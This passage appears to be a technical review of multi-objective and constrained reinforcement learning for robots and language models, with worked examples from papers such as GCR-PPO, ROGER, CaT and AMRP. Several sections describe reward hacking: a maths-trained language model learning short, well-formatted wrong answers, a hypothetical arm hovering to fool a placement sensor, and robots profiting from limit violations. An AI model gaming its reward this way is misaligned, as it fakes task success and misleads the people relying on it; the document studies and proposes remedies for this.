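Ranking objectives that each have a threshold is the same problem as a constrained Markov decision process when some policy meets every threshold. If the thresholds conflict and no policy meets them all, the constrained problem has no solution, but the ranking still determines which threshold to satisfy first. *LPPG-RL* (2025) argues for priorities on these grounds and proposes a method that looks for policy updates compatible with the higher-priority objectives.

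*LexiSafe* (2026) applies the order in phases, starting with the most important cost, then the next, then the reward, and it uses recorded data instead of new attempts. In a test with a crash cost and a speed cost, it satisfied whichever cost the researchers had ranked first before it optimised the rest. A weighted sum needed a new search for weights on each task.

### Small errors near a threshold

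A threshold can turn a small estimation error into a large loss. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, give an example with two actions. One scores 10 on the first objective and 5 on the second, and the other scores 8.5 and 6. An action's value is its second score, minus 100 points if its first score doesn't exceed 8.8, so the true values are 5 and −94. If the program overestimates 8.5 by 0.5, it values the second action at 6, chooses it and loses 99 points. (The paper gives the threshold as 0.88, but the example works only with one between 8.5 and 9.) With a single scalar reward, a wrong choice caused by a small estimation error loses no more than the size of the error.

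The researchers then studied a simulated ship that flies from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg it can fly directly, take a slower indirect route, or teleport. The aim is to find the fastest plan that succeeds at least 88% of the time. That plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly. A standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action found it in 1 of 20 runs.

Noise caused some of the failures. The algorithm kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, so a few lucky flights could lift a risky plan above the threshold. When the researchers gradually reduced the rate to zero, all 20 runs settled on the same wrong plan, indirect out and direct back, which is reliable enough but slower.

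The remaining fault comes from choosing one leg at a time. A ship at B has already survived the first leg, and from there the direct route home meets the 88% threshold by itself. The algorithm ignores the flights that never reached B, although they count towards the overall success rate.

Changing the reward to −1 for a lost ship fixed the problem in all 20 runs, but the algorithm failed again when the researchers added one more stop to the direct route. A version that committed to a complete plan before take-off found the best plan in all but one run across the variants they tried. Choosing among complete plans is practical with two planets and three actions, which allow nine plans, but 20 states with three actions would allow about 3.5 billion.

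Ding and colleagues expect neural networks to make the noise worse. They suggest policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, because these adjust the policy as a whole instead of choosing each action from local estimates. Their experiments did not test this.

### Correcting updates that conflict

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) presents GCR-PPO, a version of PPO that keeps the objectives separate. Its value network has a separate output for each reward term, so the method can estimate how much better or worse than expected each action was for each term. The method uses these estimates to calculate a gradient for each term, which is the change to the policy's parameters that would improve that term fastest.

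Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, because a small step that improves one term then worsens the other. In that case, GCR-PPO removes the conflicting part from the lower-priority gradient:

$$g_{\text{low}} \leftarrow g_{\text{low}} - \frac{g_{\text{low}}\cdot g_{\text{high}}}{\lVert g_{\text{high}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{high}}$$

The order of priority matters a great deal. Suppose a policy has only two parameters, the gradient for placements is (1, 0), and the gradient for gentleness is (−2, 1). The last two columns show how fast each objective changes, to a first approximation, if the policy moves in the resulting direction:

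| Rule | Resulting update | Placements | Gentleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (−1, 1) | −1 | +3 |
| Correct gentleness, then add | (1, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| Correct placements, then add | (−1.8, 1.4) | −1.8 | +5 |
| Correct both, then average | (0.1, 0.7) | +0.1 | +0.5 |

GCR-PPO gives the task priority over safety, as in the second row. When penalties for torque, joint limits and similar quantities conflict with the task, it corrects the penalties. In this example, the arm moves more roughly.

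The researchers compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 simulated robot tasks, training each method ten times per task. GCR-PPO had the higher average reward on ten tasks, and its average gain was 4.6%, measured relative to the midpoint of the two scores. The difference was statistically significant on five tasks, with GCR-PPO better on four and PPO better on one. The gain tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicts. It was 34% on this measure for a two-legged robot that had to walk and manipulate objects, but ranged from −0.8% to +1.0% on four tasks with ordinary robot arms.

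The researchers also added up to four style objectives to humanoid running and up to six to throwing. GCR-PPO's average gain over PPO, again measured relative to the midpoint of the two scores, was 80% on running and 3% on throwing. Without the priority for task terms, the gain on running fell to 31%, and the gain on throwing became a 65% loss. Ordinary PPO often optimized one easy term and not the rest, so much of GCR-PPO's advantage seems to come from finding better policies for the same reward.

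The researchers gave both methods the same reward terms and scored them on the total, so these results measure performance rather than gaming. A robot that exploited a loophole more effectively would have counted as an improvement. If the cup-placing arm could trigger the sensor by hovering, GCR-PPO would treat the sensor's count as the task and protect it from every penalty that conflicted with it.

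Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) had earlier used the same kind of correction for safety in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They started from CRPO, which updates the policy only to reduce the cost while a limit is broken and only to increase the reward otherwise. Near the limit, CRPO can switch back and forth, with each update undoing part of the previous one.

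Their method adds a band around the limit. When the cost is above the band, the method only tries to reduce the cost, and when it is below, the method only tries to increase the reward. Inside the band it does both, and if the gradients conflict it corrects each one, as in the last row of the table. In simulated walking and standing-up tasks, it did better than CRPO on both reward and safety. The cost settled at the edge of the band when the band was fixed, and at the limit when the band shrank to nothing. The researchers also left safety out of the first 640,000 steps of some experiments to encourage exploration, which would be risky on a real robot.

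### Weights that rise near a limit

ROGER, a method by Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, shifts weight from speed to the tilt penalties as the robot nears a tilt limit. At 60% of the sideways limit and 30% of the forward limit, the two penalties get weights of 0.36 and 0.09, the squares of those fractions, leaving 0.55 for speed. With ROGER, a four-legged robot walked about twice as fast as it did with a tuned fixed penalty.

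The program estimates the tilt at each moment of the stride from recent attempts, with a margin of three standard deviations to allow for exploration. Speed therefore counts for less at moments when the body usually leans and for more when it is level. During training on a real robot, the body began to rock after about 220 attempts. The penalty weights rose, the robot slowed slightly, and it corrected its gait within about five attempts.

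The shape of a fixed penalty also mattered. In simulation, fixed-weight penalties that rise steeply near the limit reduced the estimated probability of tilting too far from 0.85 to between 0.16 and 0.60. The tuned fixed penalty, which is proportional to the tilt, did far better. The simulated one-legged hopper travelled 20% farther and used 57% less torque with ROGER than with the standard fixed weights.

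ROGER's guarantees assume that the best behaviour incurs almost no penalty and that small changes to the policy cause small changes in movement. Even the four-legged robot could fail if the learning rate was too high. The method also handles only limits on the robot's own body, such as tilt and torque, not limits that depend on its position in the world.

Such weights do not discourage a robot from exploiting a safe loophole. Hovering uses none of the allowance for hard contacts, so ROGER's formula would keep 100% of the weight on the sensor's count.

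### Cutting off the reward at a violation

Training programs often end an attempt when the robot falls or crashes, so it loses any reward it would have earned afterwards. Ending the attempt at every small violation of a constraint can make the robot overcautious and prevent it from learning. *CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", therefore ends the reward with a probability that depends on how serious the violation is. The robot keeps moving in the simulator, but its future rewards count for less.

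If δ is the probability of termination at each step, the robot maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t}(1-\delta_k)\right) r_t\right]$$

The product is the probability that the reward has not yet been terminated. Solving the problem requires no multiplier or separate cost network, so ordinary PPO can do it with small changes.

In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) used the method to train a four-legged robot with an arm in simulated lunar gravity. The robot had to bring its hand to a target position and orientation up to 2.5 metres away. For each limit, the program divides the current violation by a running estimate of the largest violation seen in training, then multiplies the result by a maximum probability. The highest result across all limits is δ.

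The maximum δ is 1 for hard limits, which cover falls, foot impacts above 150 newtons and contact by any part of the robot other than the feet. It is 0.25 for soft limits, such as those on torque and walking speed. If the robot exceeds a soft limit by half the largest recorded excess, δ is 0.125. After ten such steps, or a fifth of a second, later rewards have 26% of their usual weight.

Because only the highest result counts, a robot that is already breaking one limit badly can break another slightly with no added penalty. The robot also still gains by breaking a soft limit whenever the extra task reward exceeds the expected loss. It did this with its walking speed limit of 0.25 metres a second. At that speed, it could just cover 2.5 metres in a 10-second attempt, so it had to walk faster to have any time left at the farthest targets.

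The researchers trained four versions and measured how much of the time each one exceeded a limit:

| Limit | All limits active | Hard limits only | No speed limit | No posture limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.9% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Walking speed | 11.6% | 22.7% | 21.8% | 12.8% |
| Leg posture | 6.5% | 38.6% | 7.9% | 52.9% |
| Foot slipping | 2.5% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

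With all limits active, the robot broke no hard limit in 5,000 simulated attempts, and its hand ended on average 3.2 centimetres from the target. When the researchers removed one limit, the robot broke mainly that one, so the others did little to prevent the harm it covered. Without the posture limit, the legs were out of position even more often than when all the soft limits were missing. The remaining limits may have pushed the robot towards the one kind of movement that was still unrestricted. But the table seems to compare single training runs, and it records how often the robot broke each limit, not by how much.

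### How a violation makes bad behaviour cheaper

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found that termination interacts badly with ordinary penalties. Suppose the reward at a step is r⁺ − λψ, where r⁺ is the task reward, ψ is something the designer wants to discourage, such as joint power, and λ is its weight. The program multiplies the whole reward by 1 − δ, which gives

$$(1-\delta)\,r^{+} - \lambda(1-\delta)\,\psi$$

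So the penalty shrinks along with the task reward. With δ = 0.25, the penalty per unit of power is 25% lower than usual, and with δ = 1 it is zero. Joint power rises with torque and joint speed, and excessive torque or joint speed also raises δ. The penalty is therefore weakest when the robot is likely to be using too much power.

If penalties outweigh the task reward, a violation can even raise the return. Let V be the expected future return from the next step. The value of the current step and everything after it is then

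$$(1-\delta)\,(r + \gamma V)$$

When r + γV is positive, a larger δ lowers this value, as the designer intended. When it is negative, a larger δ raises it toward zero, so the robot gains by breaking the limit. Freitag and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling their mobile robot's rewards so that it would not benefit from crashing early.

For example, suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 1.5 for power. Its reward is −0.5 without a violation and −0.375 with a violation that gives δ = 0.25, so the violation raises the reward by 0.125 at that step alone.

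The researchers fix this by making every term zero or positive. They replace the power penalty with a reward for low power, proportional to exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets how quickly the reward falls as power rises. If this term has a weight of 1.5 and the exponential is 0.2 at the robot's current power, the step earns 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 without a violation and 0.975 with one. Because no reward is negative, a violation can no longer raise the return.

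The remedy solves only part of the problem. If using less power would raise the exponential from 0.2 to 0.4, the saving is worth 0.3 normally but 0.225 during the violation, so the incentive is still 25% weaker. At δ = 1, the incentive is still zero. The exponential also flattens out, so a robot that already uses a lot of power loses little by using more. The researchers did not train a version with ordinary penalties, so we can't tell from their study how much the change helped.

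### Multiplying terms instead of adding them

The lunar robot's task reward multiplies three terms, for the hand's position, the hand's orientation, and how close the body is to the target. Multiplying them, like the gate in Li and colleagues' reward for generated videos, prevents a high score on one term from making up for failure on another. If position scores 0.9 and orientation 0.1, their average is 0.5 but their product is 0.09.

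However, multiplying terms together can't correct a fault in one of them. The position term is exp(−e/σ), where e is the distance from the target. The researchers reduce σ in steps as the hand gets closer, so that the reward stays informative at every distance. With the values they report, σ is 15 centimetres at a distance of 12 centimetres and 2.5 centimetres at a distance of 2 or 3 centimetres. The position term is 0.45 at both 12 and 2 centimetres, but only 0.30 at 3 centimetres. An arm that could not get closer than 3 centimetres would earn more by stopping at 12.

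The trained robot did not exploit this, since its average error was 3.2 centimetres. According to the paper, a smoothly changing σ would make the reward rise steadily as the error shrinks. None of the limits in the study would have stopped an arm from waiting 12 centimetres away.

### When easy objectives crowd out the task

Adding rewards together can cause problems even when each one measures what it should. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with language models in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Each reward was at most 1, and all three had equal weight in the sum.

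By training step 40, the model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Between steps 35 and 40, the reward for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because the other two rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2.

A wrong answer with the right format and length scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, while a correct answer with the wrong format and length scores only 1. The program uses GRPO, as SafeDojo does, so once nearly all the answers it compares are short and wrong, it rarely has a correct one to reinforce.

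Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. It raises the weight of a reward that lags behind the others, varies widely or has stopped improving. The part that measures lag is

$$S_i = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,5(\bar{\mu} - \mu_i)}\right)$$

where μᵢ is the recent average of reward i and μ̄ is the average over all the rewards. Suppose correctness averages 0.2 and the other two average 0.95. If the remaining parts of the formula are equal, correctness gets a weight of 2.51 and the others 0.245 each. A correct but untidy answer then earns 2.51, and a tidy wrong one 0.49.

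These are the average test scores, out of 100, for one of the models:

| Training | Correct | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| More weight on whatever is improving fastest | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The third row shows an earlier method of changing the weights, which beat equal fixed weights on all three measures. Training with equal weights had therefore failed to find a policy that its own reward ranked higher, a failure to learn like the one Freitag and colleagues found in robot arms. AMRP improved correctness but did worse on format and length, and its average is lower than that of equal weights. Its result is better if correctness matters most, but that judgment no longer weights the objectives equally.

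Yuan and colleagues did not test any robots, but the mechanism could easily occur in them, since robot rewards often combine a term for rare success with easy terms for smoothness or posture. The size of the effect may not carry over, because most of the robot studies use PPO. When Yuan and colleagues trained the same model with PPO and equal weights, it answered 54.3% of problems correctly, close to its score before training. AMRP raised this to 57.8%.

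Using AMRP for safety also carries a risk. Once a robot rarely causes harm, its safety score is high and stable, so AMRP would shift weight from safety to the lagging task. The cup-placing arm might then switch from Slow to Fast. ROGER also relaxes its penalties when the robot is safe, but it restores them as the robot nears a stated limit. AMRP has no such limit, so a robot version would need a separate constraint on harm.

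AMRP also does not check whether a reward measures the right thing. Yuan and colleagues warn that errors in the rewards can still affect the result. If the sensor's count were the only measure of placements, AMRP could not detect that the rack was empty. With both the sensor and the scale, it could help. If 20 placements count as 1, Hovering scores 1 by the sensor and 0 by the scale, while Fast scores 0.5 by both. With equal weights of 1, both total 1. The lag part of AMRP would give the scale a weight of about 1.94 and the sensor 0.06. Hovering would then earn 0.06, while Fast would still earn 1.
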